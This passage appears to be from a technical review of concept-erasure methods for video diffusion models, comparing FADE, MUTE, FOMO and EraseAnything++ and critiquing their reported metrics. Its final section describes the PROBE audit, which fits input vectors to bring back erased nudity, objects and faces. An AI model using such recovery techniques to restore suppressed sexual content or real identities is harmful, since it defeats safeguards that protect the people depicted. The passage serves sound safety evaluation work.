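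The earlier paper did not measure drift, so the drift rates cannot come from it. A separate test on SafeSora prompts also seems unaffected. In that test, the average toxicity score over five categories, as rated by GPT-4o, was 74.2 for unedited Open-Sora, 40.0 for VideoEraser, 35.9 for T2VUnlearning and 33.0 for EraseAnything++.

### Targets that appear late

A method that concentrates on the first frame might fail when the target appears later. Fan and colleagues tested this by splitting their prompts according to whether the target appears in the first frame of the unedited clip.

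| Prompts | Target in first frame | Remaining presence | Drift rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, Gen | Yes | 18.04% of frames | 6.32% |
| Nudity, Gen | No | 15.70% of frames | 9.01% |
| Objects | Yes | 5.38% of frames | 6.18% |
| Objects | No | 7.52% of frames | 8.59% |

Late targets drift more, as expected, because the drift rate also counts targets that would never have appeared in the opening. Clips with late targets would also contain fewer nude frames even without erasure, so their lower nudity rate is not evidence of better erasure. Fan and colleagues do not publish the unedited rates for each group.

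The number of clips is also missing. Ye and colleagues' Gen set for HunyuanVideo has 50 prompts. With that set and one clip per prompt, the late group would have 16 clips, which could not produce a figure of 9.01%. The test must have used more clips, but without the number it is unclear whether a gap of 2.7 points could be chance. The method at least does not fail on late targets, which fits its design of applying the same adapter to every frame.

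### Whether the first frame comes first

Fan and colleagues' main arguments for choosing the first frame are that it is causally upstream of the other frames and that concentrating on a later frame would leave the earlier ones unconstrained.

Neither reason applies to a model like Open-Sora 2.0, whose full attention over the clip gives the first frame no priority. *Causality in Video Diffusers is Separable from Denoising* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) and *MovieRoll* (2026), a paper on generating long videos, both describe joint denoising as letting later frames influence earlier ones.

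The argument works better for Open-Sora 2.0's second route, which is used for high-resolution video. Its developers first generate an image from the prompt, then a video conditioned on both the image and the text, according to *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025). But training the video model to remove a concept from its first frame would not remove it from an image that already exists when video generation starts, so the developer would also need to erase the concept from the image generator. Fan and colleagues do not specify which route their tests used.

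Their results don't settle the question. In the first-frame version, more than three quarters of the Gen clips with clean openings stayed free of nudity. The clean start may have spread through these clips, but the adapter also acts directly on the later frames and could have suppressed the concept there by itself. A better test would keep the clip-level losses and put the extra weight on the middle frame, put it on the last frame, or spread it evenly across the clip. The frame-loss formula allows all of these, but Fan and colleagues tried none of them. They show their version without the first-frame stage only in an example clip, with no scores.

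The first frame can influence every later frame in generators that make each frame from earlier ones. Bai and colleagues converted Wan2.1-1.3B into such a generator and measured how much each layer attends to past frames. Most attention to past frames occurred in the early layers, while deep layers attended mainly within the current frame. After brief retraining, the model could work without attention to past frames in the last five of its 30 layers. If a first frame free of the erased concept can keep that concept out of later frames in this kind of model, it probably does so mainly through the early layers.

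### FADE's weight edit

FADE starts with a UCE-style edit of the matrices that turn text vectors into attention keys and values. One calculation covers all the target concepts and takes about a minute. For each concept, the edit redirects the average of five text vectors, one for the name alone and four for motion phrases.

Averaging redirects more of the motion phrases but less of the name. In the earlier example, the name had the vector (1, 0) and a motion phrase had (0.8, 0.6). If all four phrases had that vector, the average of the name and the phrases would be (0.84, 0.48). An edit that redirects only this direction would leave 0.12 of each phrase's vector unchanged, compared with 0.6 for an edit based on the name. But it would leave 0.50 of the name's vector, which the name-based edit would redirect completely.

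The edit applies at full strength until the noise level falls to 40% of its maximum, then fades to 20% by the end of sampling. Li and colleagues found that keeping it at full strength throughout made textures too sharp. The edit alone leaves the targets largely visible, and it mainly helps by giving the adapters a better starting point.

The published list of phrases to preserve cannot be right for the main experiment, because it contains the other nine Imagenette classes and the same calculation is supposed to erase all ten.

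### Adapters that depend on the frame

FADE then trains one adapter per concept, attached to the first feed-forward matrix in each of Wan2.1's 30 blocks. The adapter has a constant branch of rank 4 and a gated branch of rank 2:

output = W × x + B0 × (D0 × x) + B1 × (φ ⊙ (D1 × x))

A network with 290 parameters computes the gate φ, a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, from the latent frame's relative position in the clip and the denoising step. Suppose D1 × x is (2.0, 1.0) for a token. If the gate is (0.9, 0.8) in the middle of the clip, the gated branch passes on (1.8, 0.8). If the gate is (0.3, 0.2) in the opening, the branch passes on (0.6, 0.2) for the same token. The constant branch gives the same output in both cases.

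FADE's gate does not receive the clip's content. It can learn that parachutes usually need stronger suppression in the middle of a clip, but it gives the same values whether a parachute appears at frame 10 or frame 70. The adapter can detect a parachute only through the token x. This makes FADE's gate less flexible than CleanVideo's, which depends on the token's activation.

Training uses 17-frame clips, which have five latent frames, while testing uses 81-frame clips, which have 21. The gate therefore has to interpolate for most positions, and it applies what it learned about the midpoint of a one-second clip to the midpoint of a five-second clip.

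If an adapter's gate changes with frame and step, a developer cannot merge the adapter into the backbone, because no single weight matrix can reproduce the gate. The fading weight edit has the same problem, because the sampler needs the original matrices alongside the edited ones. Anyone who receives the complete FADE model therefore has what they need to run it without the erasure.

### The loss on the worst frames

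The training loss for each adapter has four terms:

loss = removal + 0.5 × worst frames + 0.5 × neutral + 0.1 × flicker

The removal term is ESD's objective. The neutral term keeps the adapter from changing predictions for ordinary prompts and for prompts about the other targets. The flicker term penalises sharp changes in the gate between neighbouring latent frames.

The worst-frames term is the part designed to reduce leakage. It uses each latent frame's error, which is the average squared difference between the prediction and the negative-guidance target. If a clip's five frames have errors of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is 0.26. A clip with an error of 0.26 in every frame has the same average, so training on the average alone would not favor it over the first clip, whose worst frame has an error of 0.9.

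FADE averages the three largest frame errors rather than using only the largest. For the uneven clip, that average is (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.37. The removal and worst-frames terms add up to 0.26 + 0.5 × 0.37 = 0.44 for the uneven clip and 0.39 for the even one. With only the largest error, the uneven clip would score 0.71.

In pilot runs that they did not publish in detail, Li and colleagues found that averaging all five frames did not close the reactivation gap. Using only the worst frame made training unstable, because a different frame could be the worst at each update. Their compromise covers three of the five frames, so it penalises the concept only mildly when it returns in a single frame.

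FADE fits Fan and colleagues' frame-loss formula. It in effect gives a weight of one third to each of the three worst frames, wherever they occur in the video, so it doesn't need to assume that the first frame matters most.

### Choosing adapters for a prompt

With 16 targets, running every adapter at full strength on every prompt would damage ordinary clips. FADE's router compares the prompt's tokens with the tokens of each target's name and takes the highest similarity. It then sets the adapter's strength:

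strength = sigmoid((similarity − threshold) / temperature)

Adapters with a strength below 0.05 stay off. When a prompt names two targets, the router turns on both adapters and adds their outputs.

Taking the highest similarity works better than comparing averages, because words such as "outdoor" and "running" dilute the target's name in an average. But one shared word can cause a false alarm. For example, the prompt "an English garden" could activate the adapter for English springer spaniels. Li and colleagues accept this risk in order to match the full name.

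They state that most neutral prompts activate no adapter, but the published settings suggest otherwise. For golf balls, the threshold is 0.320 and the temperature is 0.067. A typical golf-ball prompt scores about 0.45, which gives an adapter strength of 0.87. A typical unrelated prompt in the calibration set scores about 0.19, which gives a strength of 0.13, still well above the cutoff for activating an adapter. The claim holds only if ordinary prompts score much lower than the calibration set, which includes prompts about the other targets.

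### Erasing 16 concepts at once

The main experiment erased ten Imagenette classes, five painters and nudity from one Wan2.1-1.3B model. Calibration switched off the tench adapter, leaving 15 available. The table shows object presence, scored by the restricted classifier and averaged over the other nine classes, and Fréchet video distance on unrelated prompts.

| Method | Object presence (0–100) | FVD |
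|---|---|---|
| Unedited Wan2.1 | 77.8 | 147.3 |
| T2VUnlearning | 65.7 | 215.8 |
| Refusal vector | 60.1 | 184.9 |
| SAFREE | 52.6 | 213.1 |
| VideoEraser | 15.5 | 203.4 |
| FADE | 4.9 | 158.8 |

FADE had the lowest score for every class, from 1.8 for cassette players to 7.5 for golf balls, and did the least damage to unrelated clips. The conditions favour FADE because the other methods also had to erase all the classes at once, whereas their designers had tested them with one target or category at a time. For nudity, FADE reduced the share of flagged frames from 84% to 19%, compared with 42% for VideoEraser.

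When Li and colleagues increased the number of object classes from one to ten, the remaining presence rose from 3.1 to 4.9 and the FVD from 151.2 to 158.8, with no sudden deterioration. Erasure was no harder for prompts that named two erased objects together, such as a garbage truck passing a church. The average presence per object was 4.0, compared with 73.3 for the unedited model and 12.9 for VideoEraser.

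Combining adapters may still reduce video quality. On these two-object prompts, FADE's FVD was 12% above the unedited model's, compared with 8% in the main test. Li and colleagues found that a pattern shared by all 16 adapters makes up about 78% of their updates, measured by energy, so two active adapters apply much of the same general suppression twice.

Video quality fell more on larger backbones. With unchanged training settings, FVD rose by about 8% on Wan2.1-1.3B and CogVideoX-2B, 13.6% on Wan2.1-14B and 17.2% on HunyuanVideo-1.5. On Wan2.1-14B, FADE lowered the average presence of five objects from 90.3 to 7.2.

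Each adapter takes nearly four hours to train on one Nvidia L20 GPU, so 16 concepts need about 62 GPU-hours. The runs are independent and can go in parallel. At sampling time, each active adapter adds about 2% to the time per step.

### What each part of FADE contributes

Li and colleagues removed one component at a time. The peak column is the clip mean plus the reactivation gap.

| Version | Clip mean | Reactivation gap | Peak frame | FVD |
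|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FADE | 4.9 | 2.7 | 7.6 | 158.8 |
| Without the frame gate | 4.2 | 8.5 | 12.7 | 182.6 |
| One shared adapter, no router | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 729.1 |
| Without the weight edit | 17.1 | 8.2 | 25.3 | 225.0 |

Removing the gate improves the clip mean but triples the gap and raises the FVD. The gate can only scale its branch down, so removing it probably makes the adapter stronger everywhere, including on unrelated prompts. That would explain both the higher FVD and the lower mean. The gap grew despite the extra strength, which supports the view that an edit applied evenly across frames misses isolated frames.

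The gate alone does not keep the gap small. Without the weight edit, the gap is 8.2 even with gated adapters, almost as large as in the version without gates. Much of FADE's evenness may come from the weight edit, which leaves little of the concept for the adapters to suppress.

The shared adapter's low figures are no success, because, as noted earlier, it badly damages the generator.

The single-input gates mentioned earlier are harder to explain. Both did worse than no gate on clip mean and FVD, leaving more of the concept and raising the FVD to 220.3 with frame position alone and 204.2 with the denoising step alone. The combined gate did much better than either one on both measures. If frame position were the main source of the benefit, a gate using only frame position should have captured some of it. Li and colleagues publish one figure per version and do not report variation between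 training runs, so some of these differences may be noise.

### Clip length and missing comparisons

Neither method has been tested on long clips, although Fan and colleagues describe theirs as suited to long videos. EraseAnything++ generates at most 129 frames, about 5.4 seconds at 24 frames per second, and FADE generates at most 81 frames, about five seconds at 16 frames per second.

Almost all the evidence also comes from each method's own developers. Li and colleagues did not include EraseAnything++ among their baselines, and Fan and colleagues did not test FADE. To measure leakage, Fan and colleagues report drift rates and Li and colleagues report reactivation gaps, but neither group reports both. Running both methods on one backbone, with both measures and the same clip length, would show whether extra weight on the first frame or on the worst frames prevents more leakage.

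## Removing a movement, and keeping the motion and scene around a removed concept

The methods described so far remove things that are visible in a single frame, such as a parachute or a face. A movement is harder to identify because it may not be recognizable from any one frame. A still of a raised fist, for example, could come from a punch, a wave or a stretch.

A clip of someone sitting down, played backwards, shows someone standing up. Both clips contain the same frames, so a detector that scores one frame at a time gives them the same clip mean, peak frame and any-frame leakage. These scores therefore can't show whether a model has forgotten how to depict sitting down. Some actions, such as sticking out the tongue, are recognizable in a single frame, but recognizing a kick or a shove usually requires the sequence of frames.

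Researchers therefore score movements over the whole clip. A half-second punch takes up 8 frames of an 81-frame clip, and a clip-level score does not show which 8. An evaluator could measure a movement's temporal leakage by running a clip-level detector on short overlapping windows of the clip. Neither of the two methods below was tested this way.

### Where a movement enters the model

*Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) erases 20 forceful actions such as kicking, stabbing and biting. Its method, MUTE, works during sampling and needs no training. Before designing it, Liu and Zhang tested two parts of Wan2.1 that might encode a movement.

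In one test, they set the verb's text vectors to zero in all 30 cross-attention layers and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. They measured the movement with a motion consistency score from X-CLIP, an extension of CLIP that compares a whole video with text. A higher score means the movement is more evident. The score fell by an average of 0.70 over six actions. It fell most for pushing (1.53) and rose for punching (0.10).

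The other test changed the position code that marks each token's latent frame. Liu and Zhang scaled the code's time component towards zero, so that every frame had the same position in time. The clips became almost still, losing camera and background movement along with the target action. Because this part of the model supports all movement, Liu and Zhang chose to intervene through the text instead.

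The text test shows that the verb matters, but not where the model stores its knowledge of what a kick looks like. In Wan2.1, the prompt reaches the clip only through cross-attention, so deleting the verb there is much like writing a different prompt.

### The argument about guidance

Liu and Zhang then tried ESD, retraining all the cross-attention projections for 1,000 steps per action. The training loss fell by about 97%, but the motion score fell by only 0.23 on average and rose for three of the six actions.

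Liu and Zhang suggest that classifier-free guidance amplifies whatever the edit leaves behind. In the earlier example, the concept raised one prediction from 1.0 to 1.4. If an edit removes 90% of that effect, 0.04 remains, and a guidance weight of 5 turns it into 0.2. This happens at every denoising step, so over 50 equal steps from noise to clip, a constant leftover shifts the final value by 50 × (1/50) × 0.2 = 0.2. These numbers are only illustrative, because they did not measure the leftover.

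Guidance also amplifies the original effect, from 0.4 to 2.0, so the leftover is still a tenth of that effect. Amplification can make a small leftover visible, but it does so for every method that leaves one, including MUTE, which makes its correction before guidance.

The 97% reduction in loss also makes the explanation less convincing. The loss is a squared error, so this reduction leaves √0.03, or about 17%, of the original distance to the training target. With η = 1, ESD's target in the example is 0.6, which is 0.8 below the starting prediction. With 17% of that distance left, the prediction would be about 0.74, below the empty-prompt value of 1.0, so guidance would push the clip away from the movement. The movement could still survive if the remaining error is concentrated in a few steps or positions, or if the test prompts differ from the training prompts. The second possibility is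 plausible because T2VUnlearning benefits greatly from detailed training prompts. Liu and Zhang describe their ESD run as one configuration, not the limit of what weight editing can do.

### How MUTE corrects the prediction

1. MUTE looks for the target verb among the prompt's tokens. If the verb is absent, it generates the clip normally.
2. It makes a neutral copy of the encoded prompt, in which the average of all the prompt's vectors replaces those of the verb.
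3. At each denoising step, the model makes a prediction with each version. The difference, d = v(prompt) − v(neutral), estimates what the verb contributes.
4. MUTE measures the size of d at every position in space and time and divides it by the largest size in the clip. This gives a gate M between 0 and 1.
5. It corrects the prediction and then applies ordinary guidance:

corrected v = v(prompt) − α × M × d

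The default strength α is 5. Suppose d is 0.4 at a kicking foot and 0.04 on the wall behind it. The gate is 1 at the foot and 0.1 on the wall, so the correction is 5 × 1 × 0.4 = 2.0 at the foot and 5 × 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.02 on the wall. Without the gate, the correction on the wall would be 0.2.

Because the largest value is taken over the whole clip, the gate could let part of a movement through. If d at the foot is only 0.06 during the wind-up, the gate there is 0.15, and MUTE removes 5 × 0.15, or 75%, of the verb's estimated effect. At the kick, it removes five times the estimated effect.

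The first step is easier to exploit. A prompt about someone who "swings a boot into the door" contains no form of the word "kick", so MUTE would not act on it unless the operator had listed that phrase too. The third prediction at each step lengthens generation by about 47%.

### MUTE's results

The main test used Wan2.1-1.3B with up to three prompts per action. The table shows the drop in motion score, so a larger number means stronger suppression and a negative number means the score rose.

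| Action | Negative prompting | UCE | ESD | T2VUnlearning | VideoEraser | MUTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick | 0.26 | 0.31 | −0.06 | −0.16 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Punch | 0.95 | 0.39 | −0.66 | 0.99 | 2.43 | 3.81 |
| Choke | 0.41 | 0.54 | −1.57 | 0.45 | 2.52 | −0.40 |
| Tackle | 0.05 | −0.16 | 2.61 | −0.98 | 2.15 | 2.14 |
| Average of 20 actions | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.09 | 1.24 |

MUTE beat VideoEraser on 14 of the 20 actions, but the average margin of 0.15 is small compared with the noise. For example, MUTE's result for punching was 3.81 in the main test but −0.08 in the smaller comparison with ESD, on the same backbone.

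In a control experiment on five of the actions, MUTE lowered the score by 1.84 on average, but the score still fell by 1.19 when Liu and Zhang replaced d with a random direction of the same size. VideoEraser's average drop on the same actions is 1.28, and a drop of that size may mostly reflect a disturbed clip. Using the neutral prediction without extra strength or a gate lowered the score by 1.53. Removing the gate from the full method increased the drop to 1.97 and barely changed the picture measures, but Liu and Zhang keep the gate because they saw background artifacts without it.

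The human study is better evidence for MUTE. Seventeen volunteers compared MUTE with VideoEraser on one prompt per action, without knowing which was which. They judged MUTE better at suppressing the action in 57.9% of cases and VideoEraser better in 12.1%. They judged MUTE more realistic in 82.4% of cases and VideoEraser more realistic in 7.6%. The volunteers did not say whether the action was completely gone.

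It is less certain that MUTE preserves the scene. Compared with the unedited clips, its clips had an average SSIM of 0.31, where 1 means identical. They scored 0.69 on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference where 0 means identical. These are large changes, although stopping a full-body tackle has to change many pixels. The paper gives no such figures for the other methods.

On CogVideoX-2B, the average motion score fell only from 0.90 to 0.61. It fell for 14 actions and rose for six, including shooting, which rose from 2.03 to 3.00. Liu and Zhang suggest that joint attention spreads the effect of the verb more widely. They ran no other erasure method on this backbone, so the test gives little evidence of how MUTE compares with other methods.

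### FOMO: redirecting the target and preserving the rest

*FOMO* (Rudnik, Polowczyk and colleagues, 2026) trains an adapter on HunyuanVideo to replace the target with a chosen alternative. To erase running, it pairs "A video of a person running" with "A video of a person walking". The adapter has rank 8 and changes only the text stream's query and key projections in the dual-stream blocks. Erasing a movement takes 50 training updates.

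ESD trains the model's final prediction, whereas FOMO's erase objective trains attention outputs inside the network. The frozen model processes the same noisy clip with both prompts, and the adapter learns to produce

target output = H(original) + α × M × (H(safe) − H(original))

H is the attention output, and M is a mask from 0 to 1 that marks the region showing the target. With α = 5, an original value of 1.0 and a safe value of 0.6, a mask of 0 leaves the value at 1.0, a mask of 0.2 moves it to the safe value, and a mask of 1 moves it past the safe value to −1.0.

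To build the mask, FOMO finds one anchor in each latent frame, the video token whose query best matches the keys of the target's words. It compares the anchor's attention output with that of every other token in the frame, rescales the similarities to run from 0 to 1, and averages them over attention heads, the parallel attention computations within a block.

This design could help reduce temporal leakage. FOMO picks an anchor in every frame, however weak the match, so the erase objective covers all frames, while T2VUnlearning's thresholded mask could miss some. However, FOMO also masks a region unnecessarily in frames without the target, though the edit there should be small if the two prompts give similar outputs.

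For movements, FOMO uses only the five heads per block whose outputs differ most between frames relative to the variation within each frame. This criterion detects any change over time, so a head that responds to a camera pan could also qualify.

The preserve objective keeps attention values outside the mask close to the original model's:

preserve loss = average of ((1 − M) × (V_new − V_old))²

It applies only at the first and noisiest of the 30 denoising steps, when the scene's layout forms, and it needs no extra prompts.

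The preserve objective weakens removal considerably. On the 50 Gen nudity prompts, the erase objective alone left 2 clips unsafe (4%), while the full method left 13 (26%). However, the full method changed the clips less, with a visual difference from the unedited clips of 0.35 instead of 0.42. When Rudnik and colleagues applied preservation to the whole frame, 44% of clips were unsafe. For sexual content, many developers would prefer the erase objective alone.

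### Which movements FOMO removes

Rudnik and colleagues used the multimodal model Qwen3-VL-32B to judge whether each clip still showed the action. Dynamic Degree is the percentage of clips with substantial movement.

| Erased movement | Replacement | Clips showing it before | Clips showing it after | Dynamic Degree before | Dynamic Degree after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Walking | 100% | 20% | 90 | 70 |
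| Jumping | Standing still | 85% | 0% | 85 | 10 |
| Dancing | Standing still | 100% | 10% | 75 | 30 |
| Fighting | Talking calmly | 95% | 0% | 90 | 55 |
| Brandishing a knife | Holding a knife down | 100% | 45% | 85 | 55 |
| Sticking out the tongue | Mouth closed | 100% | 0% | 15 | 20 |

The average fell from 96.7% to 12.5%. The rates for individual movements are all multiples of 5%, which is consistent with 20 clips per movement. Brandishing a knife was the hardest to remove, perhaps because the replacement keeps the knife in view and differs mainly in how the person holds it.

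The loss of movement is partly intended, since a person who stands still moves less than one who jumps. Comparing the Dynamic Degree of FOMO's clips with that of clips the unedited model generates from the replacement prompts could show whether FOMO removed more movement than necessary. Rudnik and colleagues do not report this comparison, and they tested no other method on movements.

### Why a frozen clip scores well

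Most papers measure motion and consistency with VBench, a benchmark that Huang, He and colleagues (2023), in *VBench*, built by splitting video quality into separate measures. Four of them matter here:

- Subject consistency compares image features from the network DINO between frames, to check that the subject keeps its appearance.
- Background consistency does the same for the background with CLIP features.
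- Motion smoothness uses a frame-interpolation model, which predicts a frame from its neighbours. A small prediction error counts as smooth motion.
- Dynamic Degree estimates how far each part of the picture moves between frames, using an optical-flow network called RAFT.

For Dynamic Degree, the benchmark takes the largest 5% of the estimated movements and applies a threshold, according to *Improving Motion in Image-to-Video Models via Adaptive Low-Pass Guidance* (2025).

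A frozen clip gets the best possible score, or close to it, on the first three, because its identical frames have matching features and the interpolation model makes almost no error. A person who turns round while walking changes the features and is harder to interpolate, so normal movement lowers the scores. *VBench++* (2024) gives this as the reason for including Dynamic Degree.

The bias also appears in real generators. *Evaluation of Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2024) tested six of them and found that clips with more movement scored lower on all five quality measures it examined, with rank correlations from −0.19 to −0.75. It proposes sorting clips into 12 bands by amount of movement and averaging quality across the bands, so that a model cannot score well by producing only slow clips.

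Dynamic Degree classifies each clip as either moving or not, so the score may not change if a sprint slows to a brisk walk. It also counts a camera pan over a motionless person as movement.

Xie and colleagues report that motion smoothness is about the same for every method they tested, and take this as a sign that CLEAR does not substantially disrupt continuity over time. Smoothness alone cannot support that conclusion, because clips that had stopped moving would score just as high.

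### Lost motion on Open-Sora

Fan and colleagues measured all these effects on Open-Sora after erasing nudity, comparing their own method, EraseAnything++, with competing methods.

| Method | Dynamic Degree | Motion smoothness | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Open-Sora | 57.64 | 98.21 | 95.80 |
| SAFREE | 51.39 | 98.09 | 94.92 |
| Negative prompting | 48.61 | 97.86 | 93.45 |
| VideoEraser | 19.44 | 99.12 | 93.77 |
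| T2VUnlearning | 44.72 | 98.05 | 94.70 |
| EraseAnything++ | 55.83 | 98.17 | 95.21 |

VideoEraser lost about two thirds of the original Dynamic Degree and got the highest smoothness score. Fan and colleagues describe its clips as nearly still, with the action in the prompt never taking place. Its subject consistency did not rise, which they attribute to slow changes over the 129 frames. T2VUnlearning lost less movement, but in their example clips it removed the whole person along with the nudity. Chen and Feng's person-retention figures, described earlier, suggest the same problem on CogVideoX.

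These numbers call for some caution because, as explained earlier, several nudity and object scores in the same paper match results published for a different backbone. T2VUnlearning's score for drawing ordinary objects, 87.00, is identical to the figure its developers published for HunyuanVideo. Fan and colleagues present the motion measures as an addition to the earlier tests, so these are probably their own measurements, but an independent run would settle the question.

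Their own method also loses motion when made stronger. Dynamic Degree fell from 57.02 to 48.72 as they raised the tolerance for damage from 0 to 0.20.

Rudnik and colleagues found that T2VUnlearning lost much less movement on average across four sets of nudity prompts on HunyuanVideo. DINO similarity compares the features of matching frames in the edited and unedited clips, and 1 means they are identical.

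| Method | Unsafe clips | DINO similarity | Dynamic Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited HunyuanVideo | 53.1% | – | 48.5 |
| Negative prompting | 55.8% | 0.59 | 61.0 |
| SAFREE | 26.1% | 0.50 | 43.8 |
| ESD | 1.8% | 0.20 | 36.6 |
| T2VUnlearning | 23.0% | 0.39 | 46.6 |
| FOMO | 19.5% | 0.65 | 58.1 |

ESD removed almost all the nudity, but its clips had little in common with the originals. FOMO stayed closest to the original scenes. Rudnik and colleagues say that FOMO's motion also remains close to the original model's, but FOMO changed the clips by adding movement. Its Dynamic Degree rose by almost ten points on average, and from 29.1 to 50.6 on the Ring-A-Bell prompts.

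FOMO also lowered the share of unsafe outputs across violence, animal abuse, terrorism, racism and gore from 59.1% to 12.6%, compared with 44.7% for SAFREE. Its lead over T2VUnlearning in general video quality is small. FOMO's VBench semantic score is 69.28 in the main text but 67.05 in the detailed results, and only the lower figure is consistent with the published total. T2VUnlearning's semantic score is 67.26.

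### What lost motion does to leakage scores

A clip that freezes on a clean opening frame cannot show the concept later. Suppose a method produces 100 clips with clean openings and the concept returns in 20 of them, a drift rate of 20%. If the method also froze a random half of the clips on their first frame, about ten returns would remain and the drift rate would fall to about 10%, although the method would be no better at erasing the concept.

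If a clip is frozen on a frame that shows the concept, erasure has failed completely, but neither the reactivation gap nor the drift rate detects the failure, as with the full clip in the earlier example. Removing the subject also lowers the leakage scores.

Tests favor still videos most when the prompt introduces the target late, as about a third of Fan and colleagues' nudity prompts do. A model that never carries out the action, such as undressing, would pass many of these prompts without having forgotten anything.

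VideoEraser had a higher drift rate than T2VUnlearning in the drift test described earlier. If its clips in that test moved as little as its Dynamic Degree suggests, the comparison probably favors VideoEraser, because a concept has more chances to return in a moving clip. Calculating the drift rate separately for clips that move and clips that don't would help. Papers should also report any removal score alongside Dynamic Degree, the share of clips that keep their subject, and similarity to the unedited clip.

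However, a higher similarity score is not always better. Rudnik and colleagues give the example of a crowd and police officers around a body in the street. FOMO's edit removes the body, and the people no longer look towards where it lay. If they still stared at the empty road, the clip would be closer to the original but make less sense.

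## Whether a concept is removed or only suppressed

A clip without the target concept shows only that the erased model did not produce it for one prompt and one sample of noise, and the model may still be able to produce it from other inputs. Residual capacity is an erased model's remaining ability to produce the target without any change to its weights. A method has suppressed the concept if ordinary clips no longer show the target but residual capacity remains, and has removed it if no input can bring the target back.

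Most evaluations measure only suppression. Chen and Feng's framework, for example, defines forgetting by whether the target appears in clips the edited model generates. That may be enough for a company that runs the model on its own servers and accepts only typed prompts. But anyone who has the weights can also give the network inputs that no typed prompt produces.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction for image models in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* In guidance-based avoidance, the edited model can still draw the concept but steers away from it when a prompt names it. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes the concept unlikely under any input, so the model draws something close to it instead.

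### Why another input can bring a concept back

UCE, the closed-form edit described earlier, shows how a concept can survive a change to the weights. Its edited matrix has the form W′ = W × M, where W is the original matrix and M is a square matrix that depends on the target, the harmless substitute and the phrases to preserve. If λ is above zero, M almost always has an inverse, so for any text vector y

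W′ × (M⁻¹ × y) = W × y

If y is the vector for "parachute", the right-hand side is the original parachute output. The edited matrix can therefore still produce that output from a different input. Ordinary prompts may never produce that input, so a test that uses only ordinary prompts could miss the remaining parachute output.

### The PROBE audit

PROBE, which Xie and colleagues published in March 2026, searches for inputs that bring back an erased concept in video models. It keeps all the weights frozen and fits only a few artificial word vectors to clips of the target from the unedited model. Xie and colleagues then compare how often the target appears in videos from the unedited model, the erased model with ordinary prompts, and the erased model with the fitted vectors. They reason that whatever returns must already have been in the erased model, because the fitting changes no weights.

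The fitted input may capture the target's usual surroundings rather than the target itself. For example, an input fitted to clips of dogs could match them better by producing grass and a leash without a dog. PROBE therefore also compares the model's prediction of the finished clip directly with the target clips.

The table shows the percentage of frames with the target before and after the audit. For objects, this is the percentage of frames in which the classifier ranked the target first.

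| Target and backbone | Negative prompting | SAFREE | T2VUnlearning | Unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, CogVideoX-2B | 25.03 → 35.00 | 14.51 → 19.50 | 7.44 → 10.32 | 56.23 |
| Nudity, CogVideoX-2B | 42.82 → 56.16 | 35.16 → 56.16 | 19.63 → 28.90 | 56.14 |
| Nudity, CogVideoX-5B | 47.08 → 61.76 | 38.48 → 58.32 | 11.12 → 12.40 | 56.08 |
| Nudity, Wan2.2-5B | 56.12 → 65.28 | 45.76 → 51.68 | 18.64 → 31.28 | 67.28 |

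The rate rose in every case. To compare methods that started from different levels, it helps to calculate how much of the erased content came back:

recovered share = (audited − erased) / (unedited − erased)

| Target and backbone | Negative prompting | SAFREE | T2VUnlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, CogVideoX-2B | 32% | 12% | 6% |
| Nudity, CogVideoX-2B | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Nudity, CogVideoX-5B | 163% | 113% | 3% |
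| Nudity, Wan2.2-5B | 82% | 28% | 26% |

Shares above 100% mean that the fitted input produced more nudity in the edited model than the original prompts did in the unedited one. The fitted input may be a stronger request for nudity than those prompts. Xie and colleagues do not report how much nudity it produces in the unedited model, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from the request.

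The rates on CogVideoX-5B are all multiples of 0.04%, which fits 100 clips of 25 frames. If so, T2VUnlearning's rise from 11.12% to 12.40% is 32 frames, little more than one clip. On HunyuanVideo, which Xie and colleagues tested separately, T2VUnlearning cut the nudity rate from 78.61% to 16.67%. The full audit raised it to 20.45%, and a simpler version without the direct comparison raised it to 27.78%. They attribute the difference to HunyuanVideo's training, which builds the effect of guidance into the model's predictions and makes the audit's two objectives conflict.

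### What the audit can miss

Negative prompting and SAFREE don't change the weights, so the model keeps all its original capacity. Yet with SAFREE active, the audit raised object recognition only to 19.50%, compared with 56.23% for the unedited model. PROBE can therefore miss capacity that the model still has.

An input fitted to one system sometimes works better on a second system than the input fitted to that second system. On CogVideoX-2B, the input fitted against T2VUnlearning raised the nudity rate under negative prompting to 60.02%, compared with 56.16% for the input fitted against negative prompting itself. On CogVideoX-5B, an input fitted on CogVideoX-2B reached 12.92%, compared with 12.40% for the input fitted on CogVideoX-5B. The published recovery rates are therefore lower bounds on what a fitted input can recover.

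The result also depends on the audit's settings. For nudity under T2VUnlearning on CogVideoX-2B, the audited rate ranged from 23.47% to 28.90% when the number of reference clips varied, and from 19.43% to 28.90% when the starting point of the fit varied. The lowest rate is slightly below the erased model's own 19.63%, so an auditor who tried only that starting point would have found no residual capacity. The main results use the settings with the highest recovery, and all runs use a single random seed.

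Xie and colleagues acknowledge that failing to recover a concept does not prove its removal. In their object results, for example, the classifier never ranked garbage trucks or chain saws first under T2VUnlearning, before or after the audit. Their later paper on CLEAR reports how well T2VUnlearning's clips match their prompts on the same backbone. Garbage trucks (0.064) and chain saws (0.080) score far below the other eight classes, the lowest of which scores 0.149. The garbage-truck clips also have the worst image quality, 0.230 compared with 0.622 for the unedited model. If PROBE audited similarly damaged models, the fit may have failed because the models could no longer draw a coherent scene for those prompts.

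### Faces

Xie and colleagues audited identities only under T2VUnlearning. The scores are similarities between the faces in the clips and photographs of the person.

| Backbone | Person | Unedited | Erased | Audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | Barack Obama | 0.465 | 0.268 | 0.283 |
| CogVideoX-2B | Donald Trump | 0.650 | 0.262 | 0.297 |
| CogVideoX-5B | Barack Obama | 0.655 | 0.060 | 0.095 |
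| CogVideoX-5B | Donald Trump | 0.623 | 0.123 | −0.007 |

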